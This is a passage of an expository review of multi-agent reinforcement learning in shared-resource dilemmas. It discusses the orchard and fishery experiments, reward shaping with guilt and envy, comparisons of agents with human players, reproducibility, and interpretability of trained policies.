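The short-sighted fisher always tried to catch the maximum, which was 50 per cent more than the sustainable yield, and exhausted the stock in about fifteen periods. Q-learning avoided this but lost nearly a third of the possible profit. The two methods that estimated the growth curve lost less than 2 per cent, because each pair of successive stocks gave them information about r and K, and they had good estimates within the first hundred periods.

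Rawat designed the comparison to favour methods that use structure, and the result should be read with that in mind. The estimators were given the logistic form of the growth curve, so they only had to estimate a few parameters. With the wrong curve, they could have converged with high confidence on a bad policy. Rawat also gave the Q-learner some information by using the true r and K to set the largest catch it could try.

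This Q-learner used a table, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep learning. Rawat also tested a deep Q-network in a two-stage supply chain, again for 500 steps. By the end, its costs were 211 per period, compared with 8.0 for a planner that used a neural network to learn the dynamics and 6.6 for the optimal policy. The planner also started with the form of the optimal ordering rule, so its advantage didn't come from the learned model alone.

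This poor result for model-free learning is compatible with PPO's good result in the three-species fisheries. Rawat counted every loss during 500 periods of learning, while Montealegre-Mora and colleagues judged only the finished policy, after training it in a simulator where crashes harmed no real fish stocks. A real fishery can't be managed by trial and error for 500 years, so a model-free learner would also need a simulator, and somebody would have to estimate the growth curve to build it.

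## Emergent behaviour in a shared commons, and comparison with people

The fishery models were realistic in different ways, some in their ecology and others in how little the fishers knew. Someone who calls a simulated commons realistic could mean any of four things:

- The environment behaves like a real one, with a resource that spreads over an area, grows back and can collapse.
- The agents know what real users know, which is usually a small part of the picture.
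- The agents learn the way people learn.
- The predictions are right, so people in the same situation do what the agents do.

The first three do not guarantee the fourth. Agents could fish in a realistic simulated fishery, have only the information fishers have and learn as people learn, and still behave differently because their rewards differ from what people want. A crude model can also predict well. Hardin's argument predicts what people did in one laboratory commons, described below, when they could not talk to each other.

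### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues placed twelve independent Q-learners on a map scattered with apples, each worth a reward of 1. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many uncollected apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

When agents pick a patch down from five apples to two, each empty spot refills a tenth as fast. A patch picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) traces this mechanism to a 2010 experiment with people by Marco Janssen and colleagues. It also notes that a lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over.

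Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which works much like the beam in Gathering. A single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

An individual agent's return says little about how the group is doing, so the researchers defined four measures for the group:

- **Efficiency** is the total number of apples collected per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, the score is 0.08.
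- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, while steady picking that strips the map by step 400 gives about 200.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, out of twelve.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. Twelve agents on a larger, open map went through three phases:

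1. **Plenty.** The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever they came across. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. Apples stayed abundant, and the total harvest was close to the highest the group would ever reach.
2. **Collapse.** By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at finding apples that the stock could not recover. At the worst point, the map was bare halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when it had acted at random.
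3. **Recovery through conflict.** From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for the shooter. They then learned to do it when apples were more plentiful too. With several agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were picking, and the stock survived. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels while peace kept falling.

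During the collapse, each agent was becoming more skilled at harvesting, and all of them were earning less as a result.

### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues next let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, to test whether it would protect an area of its own. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map. It moved less than they did and collected more apples, because it harvested its own area sustainably while the others stripped the rest. This agrees with the standard economic argument that owners conserve a resource because they alone will receive the future harvest.

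In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Where each region had only one entrance, a single agent could guard it, and rewards became much more unequal. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but if one region had denser, faster-growing apples, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

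### How to read a Schelling diagram

An empirical payoff matrix for twelve players and two policies would need 4,096 cells. If the players are interchangeable, however, only the number choosing each policy matters. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, therefore needs just two curves, which show a player's payoff for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate.

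The ten herdsmen from the first section make a simple example. An extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 2 units of damage, shared equally:

| Other herdsmen who hold back | Payoff for adding an animal | Payoff for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The curve for adding an animal is 0.8 higher everywhere, so the only equilibrium is at the left end, where all ten add one and each gets −1. Both curves slope upwards because everyone benefits when somebody else holds back. In a many-player Stag Hunt, the curves cross, and both ends are equilibria. In a many-player Chicken, they cross the other way, and the equilibrium is somewhere in the middle, where some players cooperate and others defect.

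Perolat and colleagues drew such a diagram for the choice between a policy that tags and one that does not. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the mix, so the equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. The group did best with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Some conflict therefore helped the group, presumably by keeping enough agents away from the apples, but the equilibrium involved more conflict than the group needed.

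The diagram also shows that, 500 episodes into training, an agent that switched from tagging to not tagging reduced everyone else's earnings. By episode 3,000, if more than five agents were already non-taggers, another such switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers.

A Schelling diagram has the same limits as an empirical payoff matrix. All-tagging is an equilibrium when agents can choose only between these two policies, and some third policy might do better. The curves also depend on how the researchers obtained the policies. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) drew diagrams for a similar orchard game called Harvest and for Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. To get cooperators in Harvest, they changed the rules so that some agents could not pick apples where few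 remained. To get defectors in Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Like the cooperators in Gathering, these agents had trained under different rules from those of the game under study.

### What the researchers supplied

Perolat and colleagues stress that they did not assume the solution to the tragedy of the commons. The agents learned on their own to fire when apples were scarce, to guard an entrance, and to keep one another away from the trees. A game theorist who started from a list of strategies such as tit-for-tat might never have thought to include these behaviours.

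But the researchers did supply the means for this behaviour: a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps with no penalty to the user except lost time, walls with a chosen number of entrances, and, in one experiment, a monopoly on force. It is not very surprising that removing rivals relieves pressure on the stock. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

The type of beam may matter too. When an agent hits another in Harvest, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but the target stays in the game and can keep picking. Ordinary selfish agents did not reach a good outcome in this version. Harvest also had five agents instead of twelve, different regrowth rates and another learning algorithm, so the beam may not be the only reason.

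The way the researchers measured efficiency also makes the recovery look better. Time-outs do not directly reduce anyone's score, so the measure includes the apples that conflict saves but not the harm it does. In a real fishery, the closest equivalent would be crews disabling each other's boats, which might save the fish but which few people would call a solution. None of the agents learned to restrain themselves in a shared area for the good of the group. The experiment is better evidence that selfish learners can reduce overharvesting in an unexpected way than that they can learn to cooperate.

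### People in a similar commons

Janssen, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and their colleagues had already built commons as video games for people to play. Each participant moves a figure around a screen and earns money for the resources it collects. In the experiments in *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), groups that could not communicate depleted the resource rapidly and persistently. Other groups met between rounds and made informal rules. According to Perolat and colleagues, these groups often agreed to divide the resource into territories.

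In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them did. Groups that had experienced private property made different decisions after the researchers restored open access.

Depletion and territories therefore occurred among both people and agents. The depletion matches reasonably well, although it follows from Hardin's argument without any simulation. The territories match less closely, because people agreed on theirs while the agents' depended on force. People also found their solutions within a few rounds, whereas the agents needed thousands of episodes.

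Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to officials. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough, and point out that other animals also manage shared resources. This is plausible, but it gives little reason to think that people reach their agreements in the same way, especially as the groups that could not talk did so badly.

### Adding guilt and envy

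Since selfish learners often fail where people succeed, many researchers have changed what the agents want. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model of inequity aversion from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Player i, one of N players with rewards r₁ to r_N, acts to maximise:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players j. The first penalty, with strength α, applies when others earn more than player i, and the second, with strength β, applies when player i earns more than others. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

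Suppose there are five players, α is 5 and β is 0.05. If one player earns 8 and the other four earn 4 each, each of the four loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 to envy and ends up with −1. The player who earns 8 loses only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 to guilt. The researchers tried a range of values for α and β, and these gave the best results.

In a game with many steps, players collect apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at each step would make little sense. Each agent instead compares running totals of recent rewards, in which a reward counts for less as it gets older. The agents can see everybody's totals.

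| Added motive | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| guilt | two of the five agents clean steadily and the group earns far more | small improvement |
| envy | no improvement | apples last much longer, but fines consume much of the reward |

Guilt promotes cooperation in Clean Up because a guilty agent can quickly reduce its discomfort by cleaning, which produces apples for others to eat. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and guilt is a much less reliable signal of when to do that. Envy promotes cooperation in Harvest because envious agents fine whoever has just taken a lot. Even one envious agent among five could keep the harvest sustainable.

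The added reward terms also make the dilemma easier to learn. Overharvesting is rewarded immediately but does its damage much later, so a learner struggles to connect the damage to its cause. Guilt and fines follow overharvesting immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the added reward, its benefit disappeared. This fits the earlier result from Externality Mushrooms.

Guilt favours cooperation only when enough of the group cooperates, as simple algebra shows. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. If a share x of a large group cooperates, a defector earns x(d − c) more than the group average. Guilt of strength w reduces the value of defecting to d − wx(d − c), which is less than c only if x is greater than 1/w. At w = 2, more than half the group must cooperate before guilt makes cooperation the better choice. The 0.05 used in the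 games is not comparable with w, because it multiplies running totals instead of the reward from a single step. The experiments still show the same pattern. Guilt worked only when most of the group felt it, and selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones.

### Testing agents against people

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct comparison so far between people and deep reinforcement learning agents in such a game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious account of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

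The researchers recruited 120 people with an average age of 21.5, put them in groups of five and paid them according to their scores in Clean Up. Each group played seven two-minute rounds in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous. Half the groups played the identifiable rounds first. In the identifiable rounds, each player had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar.

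The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition, for 100 million steps per agent, and tested them in groups of five. The agents earned a reward for apples and an added reward for reputation:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group average. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares work instead of earnings. The researchers set α at around 2.7 and β at around 0.18, so falling below the average is penalised about fifteen times as heavily as exceeding it by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned.

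| Average per group and round | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All four differences are statistically significant and go in the same direction for people and agents, but their sizes differ. Being identifiable raised cleaning by 18 per cent among people and 41 per cent among agents, and raised scores by 25 per cent among people and 78 per cent among agents. The raw totals are not comparable because people played longer rounds in an easier version of the game, where apples grew faster and could grow at higher pollution levels.

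Both papers overstate the effect of anonymity on people. The 2025 paper says anonymity "destroys" human cooperation, but anonymous groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80 per cent as many points.

One reason may be that even purely selfish players had an incentive to do some cleaning, as a Schelling diagram of the human data suggests. Hughes and colleagues classed players as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 steps in a round. When everyone cooperated, players collected 372 apples on average, while a lone defector collected 466. But a lone cooperator collected 150, compared with 110 for defectors when nobody cooperated. Players therefore had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, as in Chicken. Because the researchers sorted players by their behaviour instead of assigning them to clean, differences in skill may explain part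 of these gaps.

Identifiable agents cleaned more, but this is not very informative, because their reward penalised them for cleaning less than average and the anonymous condition scrambled the information behind that penalty. How groups organised the work is a better test, because the reward had no term for turns or territories.

The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if the same player always enters and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Five players who entered in random order would score about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above that, but people scored close to it in both conditions. The small rise among people could mean that they took turns slightly more often, or that more of them did some cleaning.

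The territoriality score falls as more players visit the same parts of the river. It fell for both people and agents when players were identifiable. But both groups also cleaned more in that condition, and spending more time in the river makes paths more likely to overlap. The drop in both groups is therefore weaker evidence that they chose the same strategy than it appears.

The 2025 paper suggests that agents take turns because turn-taking is easy to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the river soon gets dirty again and apples become scarce, so players can easily learn when to clean. Territories are harder to discover by chance, because agents that wander at random rarely stay in separate areas. On this view, a group reaches the equilibrium that is easiest to learn, which would help with the problem of too many equilibria.

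However, people showed no significant improvement between their first and last rounds in either condition. They had learned what they knew about the game from the tutorials or before the session. Hughes and colleagues suggest that experience with other video games may have contributed. The agents learned from scratch over the equivalent of 100,000 episodes, and the researchers believe the reputation reward mattered mainly because it nudged them to discover cleaning during that time. People had only a one-hour session, so they must have reached their final behaviour differently, even if it is similar to the agents'.

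The experiment also made players identifiable in two ways at once, by giving them distinct colours and publicly displaying their contributions. Participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8. This supports the reputation explanation, but the display could also have encouraged people to match one another's effort. The next section covers a separate study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). It involved nearly 5,000 people and tested whether a learned rule for allocating a shared resource helps people, rather than whether agents behave like them.

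### Explaining cooperation or fitting it

If people cooperate and agents do not, a researcher can always add a reward that makes the agents cooperate. The model then matches human cooperation, but to explain it, the researcher should also have separate evidence that people have the corresponding motive at roughly the assumed strength. The motive should also predict something that the researcher did not use when choosing it.

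The 2025 paper lists several motives that make agents clean the river in Clean Up, including guilt about earning more than others, a preferred ratio between one's own reward and everyone else's, a tendency to copy how nice others are, and a desire to influence what others do. If all of these produce cleaning, we cannot tell which one people have just from seeing them clean.

The anonymity experiment counts somewhat against some rival models. Hughes and colleagues argue that motives based only on who earns what should not depend on whether players can recognise each other, so models built on those motives would not predict the human result. They did not test this by running the rival models under anonymity. They also don't claim that theirs is the only model that could reproduce the data, or that reputation is necessarily what drives people in the game.

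The strengths of the motives are another weak point, because researchers usually choose the values that produce the most cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt expected envy to be stronger than guilt in most people. The values of 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt follow that order, but nobody measured them in people.

Wei and colleagues provide a clearer example of fitting. They combined altruism and fairness in one formula for two agents:

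u = (a · R₁^ρ + (1 − a) · R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R₁ is the agent's own return and R₂ is its partner's. A lower a makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it favour equality more. For Clean Up, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an even split of 4 each is worth 4 to the agent, while 8 for itself and nothing for its partner is worth only about 0.02.

In a version of the game where cleaning attempts failed half the time, both agents ended up cleaning in nine out of ten training runs, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse agents. This is a strong result for making agents cooperate, but the method is an odd model of people because the agents put more than twice as much weight on their partner's return as on their own. The researchers also chose a different value of ρ for Harvest, although a person's sense of fairness presumably doesn't change with the game.

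Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, derive a reward function from agents' behaviour rather than from human motives. They record how groups of agents respond to disruptions and rank the recordings by how well consumption, the apple stock, equality and access to food hold up. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked recordings. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual reward exhausted the apples less often. The method is a sensible way to design artificial agents, but it cannot show why people cooperate, because the reward comes from the outcome the researchers wanted.

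Researchers can also leave the agents selfish and give them a rule. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) let agents forage for berries, one kind of which poisoned them after a long delay. Agents that broke a taboo on the poisonous berry changed colour, and any agent that punished them gained a net 15 points. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to enforce and obey the rules, because it gave them more practice at punishing. Researchers could test this prediction on people. However, the environment supplied the rules and rewarded the enforcers, so the model does not explain how a group comes to have rules.

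Some evidence does favour inequity aversion as an explanation. Hughes and colleagues put their agents in simple games based on the dictator game, in which people often give away part of their money to a stranger. Guilty agents gave up apples they could have kept, and envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining anything. The same two motives therefore produce behaviour like people's in a different setting. But the test is not fully independent, because economists developed the theory partly to account for behaviour like this.

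Explaining cooperation by a social preference leaves open why people have that preference. The 2025 paper describes work by Jane Wang and colleagues (2019), who let the strength of agents' social motives evolve. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own reward, but they could evolve when the success of group members was linked.

A stronger test would measure each person's guilt, envy or concern for reputation in a separate task, build agents to match, and see whether the agents' behaviour predicts who cleans the river.

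## What becomes harder to explain

A model may be interpretable in one sense but not in others. A formula is interpretable because it shows how the outcome depends on each parameter. An account of behaviour is interpretable if it explains why agents act as they do. Researchers who study neural networks usually want to know what a network's internal numbers represent and how they lead to an action. Experimenters also want confidence that a rerun would give the same result.

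A solved game provides a formula for the players' behavior and an explanation of it. In the fish war, each country takes (1 − αγ)/(2 − αγ) of the stock, so more patient countries take less. The derivation also shows that rivals overfish because each expects to lose part of whatever it leaves in the sea. Anyone who repeats the algebra will get the same answer. A trained network provides none of this by default. Researchers can run its policy as often as they like, but they still have to work out why it behaves as it does.

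### A threshold and a grid

If both players use grim trigger in the repeated donation game, cooperation is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. A defector saves c once and then loses b − c in every later round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. The formula also covers cases nobody has tried. Multiplying both b and c by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, while doubling c alone doubles it.

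Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the formula trains agents at γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Even if training worked perfectly, the results would show only that behaviour changes somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. To find out how the payoffs matter, the researcher could try five values each of b, c and γ, which makes 125 combinations, or 625 training runs at five runs each. The results might suggest that agents cooperate more as b rises and c falls, but they wouldn't prove that the payoffs matter only through their ratio.

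A grid also doesn't show why agents cooperate at some values of γ but not others. If they cooperated at 0.7 but not at 0.5, they might have learned Pavlov, whose milder punishment sustains cooperation here only when γ is above one half, or they might have learned badly.

The formula gives the conditions under which cooperation can last, but it doesn't predict that anyone will cooperate, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. The simulations at least show how one kind of learner behaves.

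### Running the same experiment again

Training depends on random numbers, which set the network's initial weights, determine when an agent explores, and often determine what the environment does next. Programmers can fix the sequence with a starting number called a seed, but don't always. The code for *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) accepts a seed, but the reported experiments used it only to label runs. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can repeat a run exactly, but the three runs of each configuration are still valid independent samples.

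Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, but it doesn't make the result typical. *GzDRL* (2026) describes ten PPO training runs on a simulated hovering task in which only the seed varied. The learning curves coincided for the five runs that shared a seed and spread widely for the five that used different seeds. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns that identically configured reruns of one of its tasks can diverge substantially.

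*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for games that mix cooperation and competition, has separate standards for rerunning a fixed policy and rerunning training. Reruns of a fixed policy matched the published trajectory to within about two parts in ten million. A rerun of training only has to produce a learning curve within one standard error of the published one.

In social dilemmas, the variation between runs depends heavily on the game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in nine games, most of them adapted from Melting Pot. Under one reward-sharing scheme, agents had an average return of 1,310 in Clean Up, with a standard deviation of 410, and 163 in Coins, with a standard deviation that rounded to zero.

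Results depend on the code as well as the seed. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) for all five. With three of the implementations, half the trained agents beat a professional human tester, but with the other two, fewer than 15 per cent did. Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. One cause was that the original PPO code allowed longer episodes. Correcting this removed the difference in three games, but the differences in the other six remain unexplained.

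Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a widely cited study of DDPG with a different implementation, and two of the three conclusions they tested changed. In one, the largest network no longer outperformed a smaller one. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that larger networks make agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. That finding needs a replication with independent code. Hundal and colleagues tested single agents. Results could well depend even more on the implementation when several agents learn at once, since a small difference in one agent's behaviour changes what all the others learn from.

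### Bad incentives or bad learning?

When agents fail to cooperate, the cause may be the incentives, or the algorithm may have failed to find a cooperative policy that would have given each agent more reward. Earlier examples include the gridworld hunters that couldn't catch a wandering stag, and the fisheries that agents sustained when trained with PPO but not with DDPG.

One way to separate the two causes is to change the incentives and keep the algorithm. Guo and colleagues let agents exchange part of their rewards. In Clean Up, which has seven players, an agent might keep 40 per cent of each reward and give 10 per cent to each of the others. Another agent's apple is then worth a quarter as much to it as one of its own. The researchers varied this ratio from 0, where agents are selfish, to 1, where all rewards are shared equally. The average returns were:

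| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Agents that fully share rewards have no conflict of interest. But the same algorithm earned only 970 in Clean Up with full sharing, compared with 1,780 at a ratio of one half, so the shortfall must come from learning. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that receives everyone's rewards can't easily tell which of its actions helped, and may do nothing while others work.

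The zero for selfish agents is harder to interpret. The algorithm can learn to clean, because it did so when agents had a modest stake in one another's success. This suggests that the selfish agents lacked an incentive to clean, but sharing rewards also gives an agent that cleans more feedback to learn from. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that tries cleaning alone earns nothing. A third agent might gain by joining two that were already cleaning, so the selfish agents may have failed partly because three of them never tried cleaning together for long enough.

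Even a selfish agent's behaviour depends on how the researcher programs selfishness. Guo and colleagues tested another method, in which each agent has a target for how rewards should be divided between itself and others. The setting labelled "individualistic" has a target of nothing for the others, so the agent loses reward whenever they earn something. In the mushroom game, groups with this setting had an average return of 6, compared with 232 for agents that maximised only their own rewards. An "individualistic" agent has a reason to avoid mushrooms that benefit everyone, including itself.

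Measures of behaviour help identify such problems, but they also need interpretation. Guo and colleagues measured cooperation in Commons Harvest by how many apples remained on the map. They found that agents with strongly altruistic rewards sometimes left apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases nobody ate any. Measured cooperation was then high even though the group was doing badly.

The most direct test, which also exposed the pricing algorithms, is to hold the other agents' policies fixed and search for a better response. If one exists, the agent has failed to learn something in its own interest; otherwise, its incentives support what it is doing. In a large gridworld, however, a search that finds nothing may again reflect bad learning rather than the absence of a better response.

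### More runs

Faster simulators make it practical to repeat experiments and vary their settings. Guo and colleagues wrote their games in JAX, a programming library for graphics processors. On the same machine, a billion steps of Coins took under three hours, compared with about 150 and 1,300 hours for two versions based on Melting Pot's public code. The speedup comes from running many copies of the game at once. A single copy of the JAX version is about six times slower than the original, but 4,096 copies together run 3.4 million steps a second.

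The grid of 625 runs imagined above would take about eleven years at 150 hours a run, or eleven weeks at three hours a run. Running the whole grid could turn a rough trend into a fairly precise curve, with a good estimate of how much runs vary. But the curve would still be fitted to sampled points, and researchers would still have to explain its shape.

A faster simulator is a new implementation, so its games may differ from the originals. The SocialJax games have different maps from Melting Pot's, and agents see a grid of labelled objects instead of pixels. In the SocialJax version of the orchard, an apple with two others nearby regrows with a probability of 0.5 per cent per step, half the rate that Perolat and colleagues used. If both versions produced the same result, that would be good evidence that the result is robust, but if they disagreed, it would be difficult to tell which of these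 changes was responsible. Researchers cannot currently make a direct comparison with the results published for Melting Pot, because the code for the algorithms behind them is not public.

### Reading a trained policy

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for examining trained networks directly and list several methods developed for image and language models. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact, such as whether a rival is nearby, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the network contains that information, though the agent may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the agent uses the information by copying internal activity from one situation into another and checking whether the action changes. In Gathering, this might show whether an agent fires because apples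 are scarce or only because a rival is in front of it.

Using interpretability methods to explain multi-agent deep reinforcement learning is mostly a proposal. Poupart and colleagues call interpretability in this field "anecdotal" and warn that its methods can produce convincing but false explanations. Nobody knows the true explanation, so the ones these methods produce can't be checked against it.

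Another approach, distillation, trains a simpler model to imitate the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces each agent's network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree limited to 15 questions per decision has about 1,800 branching points, and one limited to 20 has about 4,200. A person can check a suspicious decision by following the questions that led to it, but even the smaller tree is too large for anyone to understand the agent's whole strategy by reading it.

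Researchers usually judge such a tree by how often it chooses the same action as the network. This can be misleading in a social dilemma. A tree that agrees 97 per cent of the time will choose differently about 30 times in a 1,000-step episode, and picking the last apple in a patch even once does permanent damage. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) therefore distinguishes the overlap between extracted rules from agreement in behaviour.

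*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) presents a method that chooses training examples for a whole team at once, so that the agents' decision trees coordinate. The method is designed for teams that share a goal. In a social dilemma there is no single team score to preserve, and a useful tree would also have to reproduce how an agent responds to partners who exploit it.

Sometimes plotting what a policy does is enough to explain it. The fishery manager of Montealegre-Mora and colleagues is a network that takes in three stock sizes and chooses two fishing rates, so a few graphs show most of its behaviour even though its weights mean little to a reader. The graphs also showed that in the one-species fishery, the network had correctly learned to stop fishing below a certain stock but still fished hard at some very low stocks. The researchers think this is left over from early training,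 when the stock often crashed and catching the last fish earned the most reward. Once crashes became rare, the network had little chance to correct the mistake. Plotting behaviour is much harder for an agent that sees an 11-by-11 window of a map and remembers what happened earlier.

### A learned policy that people could understand

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) started with a trained network and arrived at a rule they could explain to people. Their paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, is the published version of the study of nearly 5,000 people mentioned in the previous section.

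Four people share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, a manager divides units among them, and each person decides how much to keep as earnings and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can't exceed 200 or recover from zero. If the manager hands out everything, the group can sustain the pool by keeping 29 per cent. Each person can earn more by keeping more, at least for a while.

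The simplest managers follow a formula, where R is the size of the pool:

offer to player i = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (player i's share of the last round's returns)

Suppose four players each receive 50 units and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool then contains 58.8. An equal manager, with w = 1, offers everyone 14.7. A proportional manager, with w = 0, offers 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2. The two players offered nothing then have nothing to return, so they can never rejoin the exchange.

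To train a better manager, Koster and colleagues first used 537 games to train networks that imitate human players. They then trained a manager network to maximise the total earnings of these virtual players, and tested it on new people. Each manager played with 40 groups for 40 rounds:

| Manager | Games in which the pool lasted | Games that ended with all four players active | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
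|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| trained network | 65% | more than a third | just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the first two managers mostly because everyone earned so little. Groups with the trained manager earned about 150 per cent more than those with the proportional one.

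Koster and colleagues then looked for patterns in the network's behavior. It often cut off people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was large. To test whether pool size caused this, the researchers gave the network false figures in simulated games. It behaved much like the proportional manager when the reported pool was a tenth of its true size, and shared more equally when the figure was exaggerated. This is stronger evidence than the original pattern because a large pool usually coincides with generous players, whereas the experiment changed only the reported pool size.

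From these observations, they built a manager that uses the same formula but lets w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

A full pool gives w = 1, so everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units w is about 0.32, at 180 it is about 0.10, and at 150 it is almost zero. The manager rewards those who return the most until the pool is nearly full, and then lets everyone back in. The researchers supplied the form of the rule and chose the exponent by testing about a hundred values on the virtual players. They found that a manager who readmits people too early can offer them too little for them to take part properly.

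In a second experiment, the rule and the network both produced higher earnings than the proportional manager and did not differ significantly from each other. The rule also led to less inequality. For a third experiment, the researchers retrained the network on more human data and doubled the number of groups to 80 per manager. The network then earned slightly more than the rule, but again with more inequality. Participants clearly preferred the rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again.

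The ratings are not a fair test of the policies themselves, because the instructions explained how the rule worked but described the network only as trying to make everyone as much money as possible. The researchers kept that description vague on purpose. People may therefore have preferred the rule partly because it came with an explanation. That would still be a practical advantage of the rule, since nobody could have explained the network in a few sentences.

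The rule also describes the network only partly. It captures the feature that mattered most for the results, but Koster and colleagues report that the network sometimes cut off people who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the rule does not do. Participants might reasonably have found this unfair.

Conditions were favourable for finding a rule because the network had only nine inputs and five outputs, the researchers already had a family of simple managers to build on, and they could test their ideas on thousands of people. Even so, the rule explains only the manager. The virtual players predicted how people would respond to the manager, even though their training data included no games with it. But the virtual players are also networks, and they don't show why people returned what they did.

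### What a transparent model can hide

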